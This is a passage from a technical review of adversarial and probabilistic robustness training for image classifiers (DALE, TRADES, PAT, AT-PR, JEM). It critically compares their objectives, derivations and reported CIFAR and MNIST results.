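TRADES minimises the clean cross-entropy plus β times the same divergence. Dividing this by β gives DALE's objective with ν fixed at 1/β. Robey and colleagues treat penalty methods such as TRADES as versions of DALE with a fixed weight. They ran the TRADES baseline with β = 6, which corresponds to ν = 0.17.

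A network that gives the same prediction for every image has a KL term of zero, so minimizing that term alone would never train a network to classify. The clean loss is the only part of the objective that uses the labels. If a network is well below the limit, training can usually reduce the KL term further by making its predictions less confident, which raises the clean loss. The limit therefore controls the network's confidence as well as protecting its accuracy. At a clean loss of 1.1, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct labels is only 33%, although a DALE network trained with that limit classifies 82% of clean test images correctly.

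The KL loss also rules out starting exactly at the clean image, which is where Algorithm 1 in the conference version starts. At δ = 0 the two predictions are identical, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero and its logarithm is undefined. If the noise alone determined the direction of the first step, one-step training would use purely random perturbations. But one-step DALE reached 39% robust accuracy, so the search must have begun slightly away from the image. A single random start provides the randomness that is useful here.

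### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, with a radius of 8/255. They retrained every baseline and chose hyperparameters on a small held-out set. Accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.6 | 49.7 | 40.7 | 53 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 53.7 | 48.1 | 288 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 55.2 | 49.6 | 422 |
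| MART | 78.9 | 55.6 | 49.8 | 314 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 54.4 | 48.4 | 421 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 423 |
| DALE, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1 | 55.2 | 51.7 | 421 |

At ρ = 0.8, DALE has 2.0 points more robust accuracy than PGD training and 1.2 points more clean accuracy. At ρ = 1.1, its lead in robust accuracy grows to 3.6 points, but its clean accuracy is 1.7 points lower than PGD's. DALE takes about as long as TRADES, which fits their similar objectives.

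The paper's tables differ in two entries. The main results label the last run ρ = 1.0, but the text and the appendix give ρ = 1.1 for the same accuracies, and the appendix lists a separate run at ρ = 1.0 with 82.2% clean accuracy and 51.2% against PGD-20. The clean accuracy at ρ = 0.8 is 85.0% in one table and 83.8% in another, with identical accuracies under attack. At 83.8%, that run would not support the headline claim that only DALE combined 85% clean with 50% robust accuracy, but the run at ρ = 0.7 does, with 85.3% and 50.3%.

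The baselines may have been weaker than necessary. The 18-layer network that de Jorge and colleagues trained with PGD-10 was about as robust as DALE at ρ = 1.1, even though it was tested against a stronger attack, and it was only 1.4 points less accurate on clean images. Robey and colleagues tested DALE only against FGSM and PGD with up to 20 steps, and they don't report AutoAttack results or the variation between runs.

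On MNIST the differences are small. DALE scored 94.5% against ten-step PGD at a radius of 0.3, compared with 94.0% for TRADES and 93.1% for PGD training. Robey's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), still describes the CIFAR-10 results as advancing the state of the art in both clean and robust accuracy.

### What the limit contributes

The choice of ρ affects the results far more than the choice of method. At ρ = 0.1, which requires very confident predictions on clean images, ResNet-18 reached 93.0% clean accuracy but only 1.5% against PGD-20. The best value also depends on the network. With ResNet-50, ρ = 0.6 gave the highest robust accuracy, 52.0%, and a clean accuracy of 86.1%, while both accuracies were lower at ρ = 1.1.

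Robey and colleagues tested whether adjusting the weight ν during training matters by also running DALE on ResNet-18 with ten fixed values from 0.1 to 1.0. Clean accuracy ranged from 84.5% to 86.8%, and PGD-20 accuracy from 45.7% to 49.5%. The table compares some of these runs with runs that used an adaptive weight.

| Weight on clean loss | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ν = 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
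| Fixed, ν = 0.2 | 86.8 | 49.3 |
| Fixed, ν = 0.5 | 86.5 | 46.8 |
| Fixed, ν = 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |
| Adaptive, ρ = 0.4 | 86.4 | 44.3 |
| Adaptive, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Adaptive, ρ = 0.7 | 85.3 | 50.3 |
| Adaptive, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 |

The DALE paper concludes that the method's robustness relies on updating the weight on clean loss during training, since no fixed weight reached 50% robust accuracy. But at the same clean accuracy of 86.4%, the fixed weight of 0.1 gives 5.2 points higher robust accuracy than the adaptive run. The adaptive runs that are more robust have lower clean accuracy. Fixed weights below 0.1 might have made the same tradeoff, but none were tried, even though robust accuracy was still rising as the weight fell to 0.1. In a convex problem, every limit on clean loss has a matching fixed weight with the same solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem,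 but including a weight of 0.05 or 0.02 would have made the comparison fairer.

The limit makes the trade-off easier to set, though not necessarily better. A clean loss of 0.8 means the same thing for any network, whereas a suitable weight depends on the sizes of both loss terms and has to be found by a separate search.

The fixed-weight runs also allow the closest comparison between DALE and a method that doesn't add noise at every step. TRADES with β = 6 corresponds to a fixed weight between 0.1 and 0.2. Its PGD-20 accuracy of 49.6% is almost the same as DALE's 49.5% and 49.3% at those two weights, but its clean accuracy is about six points lower, a large gap for two objectives that differ only by a constant factor.

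The noise could account for some of the gap, but the constant factor between the two objectives is also a plausible cause. TRADES multiplies the KL term by 6, whereas DALE leaves the KL term unscaled and shrinks the clean term. All the networks used the same weight decay, which pulls the network weights toward zero at every outer step, so this pull is about six times as strong relative to the loss in DALE. The same effect might explain why, in the runs with a fixed weight on the clean loss, increasing that weight didn't raise clean accuracy and eventually lowered it. Training TRADES with its whole objective divided by 6 would test this explanation without any Langevin noise.

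### Results by number of steps

Robey and colleagues also varied the number of inner steps, using DALE with ρ = 1.0 and PGD training with cross-entropy.

| Inner steps | PGD: clean | PGD: PGD-20 | DALE: clean | DALE: PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9 | 23.7 | 87.2 | 39.0 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 36.6 | 85.4 | 47.1 |
| 3 | 87.7 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 84.5 | 43.3 | 82.8 | 50.7 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 47.9 | 82.5 | 50.7 |
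| 10 | 83.8 | 48.1 | 82.2 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 83.0 | 48.3 | 81.0 | 51.4 |

With one step, DALE leads PGD by 15.3 points. The PGD baseline was probably at a disadvantage, because its usual step size was 2/255. If the step size stayed the same, a single step covered only a quarter of the radius, which would explain why its clean accuracy was close to the 94.0% of ordinary training. FGSM training reached 40.7% against PGD-20, slightly more than one-step DALE, but its clean accuracy was much lower.

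PGD needs four steps of 2/255 to reach the boundary from the clean image. DALE's lead over PGD drops from 7.4 points at four steps to 2.8 at five, then stays at about three points up to twenty steps. A longer Langevin chain can get closer to its target distribution, so we might expect a benefit from sampling to grow with the number of steps. The steady lead fits better with a cause that doesn't depend on chain length, such as the KL loss or the weight on clean loss.

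### The plot of perturbations

The only direct evidence about DALE's perturbations is a plot made on MNIST. Robey and colleagues projected the perturbations that FGSM, PGD and DALE produced at the end of training onto the first two principal components of the training images, which are the two directions in which the images vary most. DALE's perturbations varied much less along the second component than those of FGSM and PGD. Robey and colleagues read this as a sign that DALE concentrates on the directions in which the data vary most and so finds stronger perturbations.

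But the plot doesn't measure strength. The direction in which digits differ most may not be the one that raises a classifier's loss fastest, and two directions describe little of a 784-dimensional perturbation. Each set of perturbations also comes from a different trained network, so the pattern may reflect the networks more than the search methods. If noise had made the perturbations more varied, we would expect a wider spread, but the plot shows a narrower one along the second component. If all three methods were run on the same network, the losses they reach would show whether DALE's perturbations are stronger, and the distances between repeated draws would show whether they are more varied.

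## Probabilistic adversarial training: weighting Langevin samples

Probabilistic adversarial training (PAT), which Andi Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, trains on the endpoints of Langevin chains, as ATENT does. PAT is meant to give high accuracy under random noise, whereas ATENT and DALE were meant to give high accuracy against deliberate attacks. In the derivation by Zhang and colleagues, each perturbed input gets a weight that falls as its loss rises. They also tested a version without the weights, so their results compare Langevin perturbations with PGD perturbations more directly than the results for ATENT or DALE do.

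### Robustness to random perturbations

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model stays correct under random perturbations from a stated distribution p:

PR(x) = probability that the model labels x + δ as y, for δ drawn from p.

The usual choice for p is uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise, independent in every pixel.

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that security should focus on the worst case because an attacker will look for it, while safety depends on how often a system fails. Engineers assessing a component in a benign environment can tolerate a few failures, but they need to know that the failure rate is below an accepted threshold. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* adds that guarding against rare failures can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

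The case depends on how well p matches the perturbations the model will meet. Independent pixel noise does not represent fog or a tilted camera well, and only two of the fifteen evaluation papers that Zhao tabulates use changes such as rotation and translation. Small failure rates are also hard to measure. If a model fails on an image under one perturbation in a thousand, 100 random draws will miss the failure about nine times in ten. Zhao lists estimators for such rare events, but the training papers use plain sampling.

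Andi Zhang and colleagues draw 100 random perturbations per test image at each of the scales 0.1, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.2, where a pixel's full range is 1. A scale of 0.2 is 51 brightness steps, more than six times the usual radius of 8/255. They don't specify whether the scale is a standard deviation or a hard limit.

One of their networks labels 82.4% of clean images correctly and has a probabilistic robustness of 95.5% at scale 0.1. The average therefore almost certainly covers only the images that the network gets right without noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, adopt this rule explicitly, because they see no merit in a model that is "robustly wrong". They also corrected the evaluation code of *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, which had counted misclassified images. (Andi Zhang is the first author of the PAT paper, and Yi Zhang of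 *PRBench*.)

Leaving misclassified images out of the robustness measure can favour a less accurate model, since the images it gets right tend to be the easy ones, which are also least affected by noise. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy removes this advantage. The product is the share of cases, over all test images, in which the model is right both before and after the noise is added.

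### A density with two factors

The density behind PAT comes from an earlier attack. In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) studied targeted attacks, which push a classifier towards a chosen wrong label. They described the altered images as samples from a product of two distributions. The victim distribution favours images that the classifier gives the chosen label, and the distance distribution favours images close to the original. A Gaussian distance distribution corresponds to a penalty on the squared ℓ2 distance from the original. They replaced that Gaussian with a generative model fitted to the original image or to transformed copies of it, so that an attack could change many pixels and still leave a natural-looking picture.

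PAT keeps the Gaussian and drops the target label, so the victim factor now favours any image with a high loss:

p(δ) ∝ exp( c₂L(δ) ) · exp( −c₁‖δ‖² ).

Andi Zhang and colleagues set c₁ = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.42. These values give ATENT's ℓ2 density with γ = 1.43 and a temperature of 2.4 instead of 1. Perturbations have no maximum radius, and the only hard limit is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

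With these constants, an exact sample would look like television static. The Gaussian factor has a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel, which is wider than the pixel range, so even a pixel's least likely value has at least 74% of the density of its most likely one. The loss factor hardly changes this. With the gradients of the linear CIFAR-10 example, where FGSM at 8/255 raises the loss by 5, it changes each pixel's density by about 2% across the pixel range.

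### The chain and its noise

For each image, the inner loop works as follows.

1. Start from a picture of uniform random noise.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.001 to every pixel, and clip the pixels to the range 0 to 1.
3. Compute the gradient of c₂L(δ) − c₁‖δ‖² and clip each coordinate to lie between −1 and 1.
4. Move the picture by 0.3 times the clipped gradient, and clip the pixels again.
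5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the chain has taken 100 steps.

The distance penalty removes 18% of the displacement at every step, so 2% of the random starting displacement is left after 20 steps and about two billionths after 100. If the loss is linear with gradient g, the chain settles at δ = 0.7g wherever it starts. On a curved loss, the starting point can still determine which of several maxima the chain reaches.

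The noise added over the chain gives each pixel a spread of about 0.0014, roughly a third of one brightness step. Sampling from the stated density would take σ = 0.77, which is 775 times the 0.001 used. Andi Zhang and colleagues consider 0.001 enough to explore the neighbourhood of the image, but noise this small leaves the chain close to plain gradient ascent, as in ATENT.

PAT has no fixed radius, so the size of its perturbations depends on the network. In the linear example, each pixel moves by about 9 brightness steps. If training flattens the loss until FGSM raises it by only 1, each pixel moves by about 2, while PGD would still push most pixels by 8. PAT's perturbations therefore become smaller as the network becomes more robust, unless the loss curves upwards strongly enough to compensate.

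### The bound is Markov's inequality

Andi Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that adversarial examples lie where the distance and victim distributions overlap, so that pushing the two apart should make such examples rarer. They prove the bound

PR ≥ 1 − [ log Z − H − KL ] / γ*.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distance distribution from the victim distribution, Z is the victim distribution's normalising constant, and H is the entropy of the distance distribution. The constant γ* is c₂ times the smallest loss at which the classifier makes an error.

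Writing out the divergence gives KL = log Z − H − c₂E[L], where E averages over the distance distribution. Substituting this into the bound cancels both log Z and H:

PR ≥ 1 − c₂E[L]/γ*.

The factor c₂ also cancels, because γ* contains it. This leaves Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with average m is at least a with probability at most m/a. Here the quantity is the loss, and a is the smallest loss at which an error can occur. The paper's appendix gives this reduced form, which uses the average loss under Gaussian noise and no adversarial examples.

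The bound is also loose. A misclassified image gives its correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least 0.69, and the smallest such loss is usually close to that. An average loss of 0.35 under the noise would therefore guarantee a probabilistic robustness of only about 50%. With c₁ = 0.3 the bound guarantees nothing, because samples from the distance distribution are static, and a classifier's loss on static can hardly be much lower than the 2.3 from uniform guessing. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would need c₁ = 12.5.

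### Why exact weights would undo the attack

To lower the bound's average loss, Andi Zhang and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and weights them to estimate an average over another. They draw perturbations from the adversarial density and weight each by exp(−c₂L), which cancels the density's factor exp(c₂L) and leaves only the Gaussian.

By their Theorem 5, the weighted gradient for one image converges, as the number of exact samples grows, to the average gradient under the distance distribution, which is the gradient for training on Gaussian noise. A single draw of Gaussian noise would estimate that gradient without bias and without an inner loop. The 100 Langevin steps find inputs with a higher loss, but by this theorem the weights then remove the preference for them.

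The algorithm the authors ran differs from the theorem in two ways, and both restore the attack's effect. It draws one perturbation per image and normalises the weights over a batch of 256 images. Each weight is therefore relative to other images, so the weighting reduces the influence of hard images instead of extreme perturbations of the same image. With the theoretical weights, an image with a loss of 5 would count about an eighth as much as one with a loss near zero. Training would concentrate on the easiest images, which the authors call catastrophic weight collapse.

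They avoid it by replacing c₂ in the weights with a much smaller constant, β = 0.001. Losses of 0 and 5 then get weights that differ by 0.5%, so the adversarial part is almost unchanged, but the weighting has almost no effect. A second theorem shows that, with exact samples and very large batches, training this version follows the gradient of a soft maximum over Gaussian noise, with some reweighting of the images. Removing the weights would change the temperature of that soft maximum from 2.387 to 2.381. The authors also prove a bound for this objective, which is looser than the bound for the plain average over noise.

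In practice, PAT is adversarial training with a soft penalty on ℓ2 length. Its theory supports training on Gaussian noise at least as well as it supports using the attack.

### Langevin perturbations against PGD

The unweighted version gives every Langevin endpoint the same influence on the outer step. The table compares it with PGD training at 8/255. WRN-50-2 is a wide residual network with 50 layers, and CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 classes. PR is probabilistic robustness, all values are percentages, and the last column is clean accuracy multiplied by PR at 0.2.

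| Dataset and network | Perturbations | Clean | PGD-20 | PR at 0.1 | PR at 0.2 | Right before and after noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Langevin | 82.96 | 32.15 | 94.86 | 79.81 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 76.49 | 46.54 | 95.59 | 79.98 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | Langevin | 79.06 | 31.99 | 94.63 | 79.25 | 62.7 |
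| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 54.50 | 22.48 | 89.27 | 46.90 | 25.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Langevin | 53.21 | 16.84 | 90.47 | 59.83 | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | PGD | 49.55 | 24.04 | 92.06 | 58.99 | 29.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | Langevin | 50.17 | 16.92 | 91.65 | 63.98 | 32.1 |

Langevin training gives 6 to 15 points less robust accuracy than PGD training, but its probabilistic robustness at noise scale 0.2 is 2.8 to 12.9 points higher in three of the four pairs. In the fourth, CIFAR-10 with WRN-50-2, PGD training is ahead at all four noise scales. PGD training is also ahead in three of the four pairs at noise scale 0.1. In the last column, Langevin training leads in every pair, including CIFAR-10 with WRN-50-2, where its higher clean accuracy outweighs its lower score under noise.

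Andi Zhang and colleagues think PAT has lower robust accuracy because it avoids overfitting to anomalous worst cases. A simpler explanation is that its perturbations are weaker. The baselines train at the same radius as the test attack, whereas PAT's perturbations shrink as the loss flattens. The paper's appendix does not report the size of PAT's perturbations, and nobody matched it to the size of PGD's.

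The gain under noise may come from the shape of the perturbations. On a linear loss, the effect of independent pixel noise depends on the sum of the squared gradients. PAT's perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so training on it adds 0.35 times the same sum to the clean loss, whereas PGD training in the cube penalises the sum of the absolute gradients. If so, gradient ascent with the same ℓ2 penalty and σ = 0 should do as well under noise. The comparison can't isolate the effect of shape, because the two inner loops also differ in the number of steps (100 against 10), the starting point and the use of the gradient's sign.

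Ordinary FGSM training collapsed in all four pairs through catastrophic overfitting, leaving the networks with a PGD-20 accuracy of 0.01% at most, yet some of them still withstood most moderate noise. On CIFAR-10, probabilistic robustness fell from 88.9% at scale 0.1 to 59.9% at scale 0.2 with ResNet-18, and from 79.8% to 21.0% with WRN-50-2. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 64.5% to 21.6% with ResNet-18 and from 39.2% to 5.3% with WRN-50-2.

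### Can the weights explain the reported gain?

Andi Zhang and colleagues conclude that down-weighting extreme examples is essential for probabilistic robustness, because PAT usually scores higher with its weights than without them. They also added the weights to PGD training, and the table shows how many points this changed each score.

| Dataset and network | Langevin: clean | Langevin: PR at 0.2 | PGD: clean | PGD: PR at 0.2 |
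|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | −0.8 | +2.9 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | −0.2 | +3.1 | −4.7 | +3.2 |

Weights this close to equal should change almost nothing. If the losses in a batch have a standard deviation of 1.5, the weighted average loss differs from the plain average by 0.002. Such a small difference seems unlikely to systematically lower the clean accuracy of PGD training by 4.7 points or raise probabilistic robustness by 3 points. But neural-network training amplifies tiny differences, so two runs that start almost alike can end as far apart as two runs with different random seeds. The changes in the table look like that kind of variation.

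The FGSM results support this reading. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-50-2, adding the weights raised PGD-20 accuracy from 0.00% to 42.63% and probabilistic robustness at 0.2 from 21.0% to 74.4%. In the other three pairs, both the weighted and unweighted versions collapsed. Andi Zhang and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to FGSM, which takes a single deterministic step and so explores too little for the weights to work. But single-step training near the point of collapse is known to vary between runs, and a half-percent change in the weights more plausibly triggered a different outcome than fixed the cause of the collapse.

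Repeated runs would show whether the gaps between Langevin and PGD training are due to chance. The authors confirm in the appendix that β was 0.001 in the main experiments, but they report no seeds, repeats or standard deviations. The larger gaps, such as the 14 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the 13 points of probabilistic robustness on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, are probably too big to be chance. The 0.7-point gap in favour of PGD on CIFAR-10 with WRN-50-2 could easily be due to chance.

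The same uncertainty affects PAT's ranking. With its weights, PAT has the highest probabilistic robustness at 0.2 in all four pairs, ahead of PGD training, TRADES, MART and three other methods designed for robustness. On WRN-50-2, it leads second-placed MART by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, and without the weights it would be more than two points behind. MART's robustness does come with lower clean accuracy, 7 to 8 points below PAT's on that network.

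PAT is also slow, as its authors acknowledge. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes about seven minutes on a single GPU, so the full 100 passes take nearly twelve hours.

### AT-PR and training on plain noise

PAT's closest rival searches for wide regions of error without adding noise at each step. Zhao set out its objective, called AT-PR, and a 2025 conference paper supplied the algorithm:

min over θ of E[ max k ],

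where k is the radius of a ball around x + δ in which the model misclassifies every input, and the maximum runs over all allowed δ. Ordinary adversarial training looks for the tallest peak of the loss, and AT-PR looks for the widest. The hope is that fixing the error at the centre of a wide region also fixes many errors around it, which would reduce the share of random perturbations that fail. Unlike an ideal Gibbs sampler, which weighs breadth against height, AT-PR counts only breadth.

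Nobody can compute the widest ball exactly, so the algorithm runs PGD from several random starts, searches for the decision boundary around each adversarial example it finds, and trains on the example farthest from that boundary. In *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 38 models and reported that the method improved probabilistic robustness more than worst-case training did, with less harm to generalisation.

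Later results for AT-PR are mixed. In the PAT experiments, AT-PR beat PGD training on probabilistic robustness at 0.2 in all four pairs, but by only 0.3 to 2.6 points, and it had lower clean and robust accuracy in all four. In *PRBench*, which shares authors with the AT-PR paper, AT-PR had 2.5 points higher clean accuracy than PGD training.

*PRBench* also includes training on random noise, the method that PAT's theory suggests. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with uniform noise of up to 8/255 or 0.12. KL-PGD finds its perturbations with the Kullback–Leibler loss that TRADES uses, then trains on them with cross-entropy. The last two columns again show clean accuracy multiplied by probabilistic robustness.

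| Training | Clean | PR at 8/255 | PR at 0.12 | Right before and after noise of 8/255 | Right before and after noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32 | 99.41 | 85.32 | 92.8 | 79.6 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 86.1 | 82.4 |
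| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 87.2 | 82.9 |

Yi Zhang and colleagues conclude from the probabilistic robustness columns that adversarial training improves this kind of robustness "for free", and they cautiously suggest that separate methods may have little practical use. The conclusion depends on leaving out misclassified images. When all images are counted, training on Gaussian noise is nine points better than PGD training at 8/255 and equal to it at 0.12. Their own generalisation figures seem to count every image. They report that PGD training's probabilistic robustness at 8/255 is 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images, and adding that gap to the test score of 99.63% would give more than 100%.

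Noise training does this without an inner loop. With uniform noise, one pass through the data took 3 seconds, compared with 30 for PGD training and 160 for AT-PR. KL-PGD took 27 seconds per pass and matched AT-PR's results under noise. However, noise training does not defend against attacks. The network trained on uniform noise had an AutoAttack accuracy of zero, compared with 46.3% for PGD training and 44.0% for AT-PR.

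The benchmark kept its training noise within 8/255, so the test at 0.12 was at almost four times that limit. Training with stronger noise might improve results there, though perhaps with lower clean accuracy. Andi Zhang and colleagues tested at scales up to 0.2 but did not include noise training among their baselines, even though it is the limit of their own method by Theorem 5.

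## Langevin sampling from the classifier's own model of images

ATENT, DALE and PAT use Langevin steps to look for high-loss inputs near a training image, while joint energy-based models (JEM) use the same update to generate new images. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues introduced JEM in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) so that one network could both classify and generate images. They found that this training also made the classifier harder to attack.

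### Energy, samples and the outer step

Before softmax, a classifier gives each class k a score f_k(x), called a logit. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training ignores the overall level of the logits. Grathwohl and colleagues use that level to define how probable the image itself is:

p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)), where E(x) = −log( exp f₁(x) + … + exp f_K(x) ).

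E is called the energy, and images with low energy are probable. Training maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is ordinary cross-entropy with its sign reversed. The second contains an integral over all possible images that nobody can compute, but its gradient can be estimated from samples of p. The outer step lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of the samples. If the samples came to match the training images, the two effects would cancel. (The algorithm that Grathwohl and colleagues print has this term with the wrong sign for a loss to be minimised, though their derivation is right.)

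The samples come from the update

x ← x − α∇E(x) + σξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise, α = 1 and σ = 0.01, on a scale where pixels run from −1 to 1. A buffer stores 10,000 samples from earlier in training. Each outer step takes some of them and runs 20 more Langevin steps. With probability 5%, a chain restarts from uniform random noise, so chains last about 400 steps on average.

| | Raising the loss near a training image | JEM |
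|---|---|---|
| The gradient step raises | the loss for the correct label | the log density, −E(x) |
| Usual starting point | at or near the image | uniform noise or an earlier sample |
| Distance from a training image | limited by a radius or a penalty | unlimited |
| Label of the result | that of the training image | none |
| The outer step makes | the correct label more probable | the sample less probable as an image |

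JEM adds far too little noise to sample from the density it defines. With α = 1, sampling p(x) would take noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 per step, 141 times the σ = 0.01 that JEM uses. At that noise level the temperature is 0.00005, which corresponds to raising p(x) to the power 20,000. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler isn't valid, and explain that at the correct ratio of noise to step size, the noise overwhelms the gradient whenever the steps are large enough to be useful.

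The images also showed that the chains hadn't converged. On CIFAR-10, images from young chains almost always looked like frogs and those from old chains like cars, whereas images from converged chains wouldn't depend on the chain's age.

### What PGD and Langevin updates share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training*, set the two updates side by side. The cross-entropy loss equals −E(x) − f_y(x), so without the sign function and the projection they are:

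- PGD: x ← x − α∇E(x) − α∇f_y(x)
- Langevin: x ← x − α∇E(x) + √(2α) ξ

The PGD and Langevin updates both contain the term −α∇E(x), which makes the image more probable under the model. PGD adds a term that pushes the image away from its correct class. PGD also starts at a training image and must stay within the radius, so it explores only the surrounding region, while Langevin sampling starts from noise and relies on further noise to explore. Wang and colleagues therefore describe PGD as a biased way to sample from the model.

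Despite the shared term, the two updates can point in different directions at the start. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. A small increase in the correct logit alone raises −E by 0.99 times that increase and lowers the loss by 0.01 times it. The density gradient therefore pushes strongly towards this change, while the loss gradient pushes against it. Once the attack has succeeded and a wrong class has nearly all the probability, both updates raise that class's logit, and the comparison fits much better.

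Wang and colleagues make a similar comparison for the outer step. Let x̂ be a sample from the model and ŷ a label drawn from the classifier's probabilities at x̂. The gradient of log p(x, y) with respect to the weights is the average of

[∇f_y(x) − ∇f_y(x̂)] + [∇f_y(x̂) − ∇f_ŷ(x̂)].

The second bracket averages to ∇ log p(y|x̂), the gradient adversarial training uses when x̂ is a PGD-perturbed input. The first bracket, which ordinary adversarial training omits, pushes the correct-class logit higher at the training image than at the sample.

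Because of that omission, adversarial training alone can't determine how probable an image is. Adding the same function of x to every logit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged at every perturbed input, but it can change p(x) into almost any other density. TRADES has the same limitation because it compares only softmax probabilities.

### Stability, robustness and image quality

Wang and colleagues say that adversarial training is generally more stable in practice than JEM. They attribute this to PGD's restriction to the neighbourhood of real images and to the intermediate pair (x̂, y), which links the training pair to the sampled one. Their experiments measure robustness and image quality, so the stability claim is based on general experience. The difference in stability may also come from the losses, because cross-entropy can't fall below zero, while JEM's difference between two energies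 has no lower limit and the outer step can keep reducing it by pushing the samples' energy up.

To improve robustness, they also penalized the squared difference between the correct-class logit at the clean image and at the perturbed input. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured against PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
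| ResNet-18 | PGD | 83.7 | 52.2 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 82.5 | 54.3 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD with logit penalty | 81.5 | 55.2 |
| WideResNet-34 | PGD | 86.8 | 53.6 |
| WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 83.4 | 57.0 |
| WideResNet-34 | PGD with logit penalty | 86.6 | 57.0 |

The penalty added 3.0 to 3.4 points of robust accuracy over PGD training. All the perturbed inputs came from PGD, so these results support the penalty but are not evidence about Langevin noise.

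Wang and colleagues tested image quality by generating pictures from a ResNet-50 that others had trained with PGD and computing two standard scores. The Inception score is higher when a separate network classifies the pictures confidently and into varied classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Plain Langevin sampling gave an Inception score of 9.65 and an FID of 63.3. Their best variant for this network, which also raises the logit of a chosen class, gave 9.80 and 55.9. JEM's published scores are 8.76 and 38.4, so the PGD-trained network has a better Inception score but a worse FID.

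The Inception scores may not be comparable, because Grathwohl and colleagues got 7.13 or 8.76 for JEM depending on whose code they used. Still, a network can generate recognisable pictures without having trained on Langevin samples.

### JEM's robust accuracy

Grathwohl and colleagues attacked 300 CIFAR-10 images using PGD with 40 steps and 20 restarts. JEM was considerably more robust than an ordinary classifier, but less robust than adversarially trained networks at many radii. Its clean accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture without generative training.

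*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 40.5% accuracy for JEM under perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5, compared with 75.7% for PGD training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 7.3% for JEM under PGD, presumably at 8/255, compared with 0.06% for ordinary training and 55.1% for PGD training. JEM thus gives modest protection. Some of it may come from the Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 4 brightness steps that JEM adds to its training images.

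Langevin steps can also clean an attacked image at test time, by moving it towards higher density before the network classifies it. Grathwohl and colleagues found that one or ten steps made JEM more robust. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues, 2018) took the gradient from a denoising network. *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI* (Crum, Sunny and colleagues, 2025) cleaned images with a separate energy model and found that training this model with more Langevin steps made the classifier more robust. Cleaning doesn't perturb the training images, so these gains aren't evidence for Langevin adversarial training. As with the noise layer of Schwinn and colleagues, the randomness also makes attacks harder to compute, so Grathwohl and colleagues averaged their attacks over several noise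 draws.

### How JEM training diverges

The models in the original JEM paper regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them from saved weights or with a lower learning rate. They traced the problem to the buffer, which occasionally supplied a sample with far higher energy than the rest. The gradient from such a sample was orders of magnitude larger and disrupted the weights. Clipping gradients or energies didn't solve this without harming the results. Late in training, they stabilised runs by doubling the number of Langevin steps to 40. Runs that started every chain afresh needed at least 80 steps and still eventually diverged.

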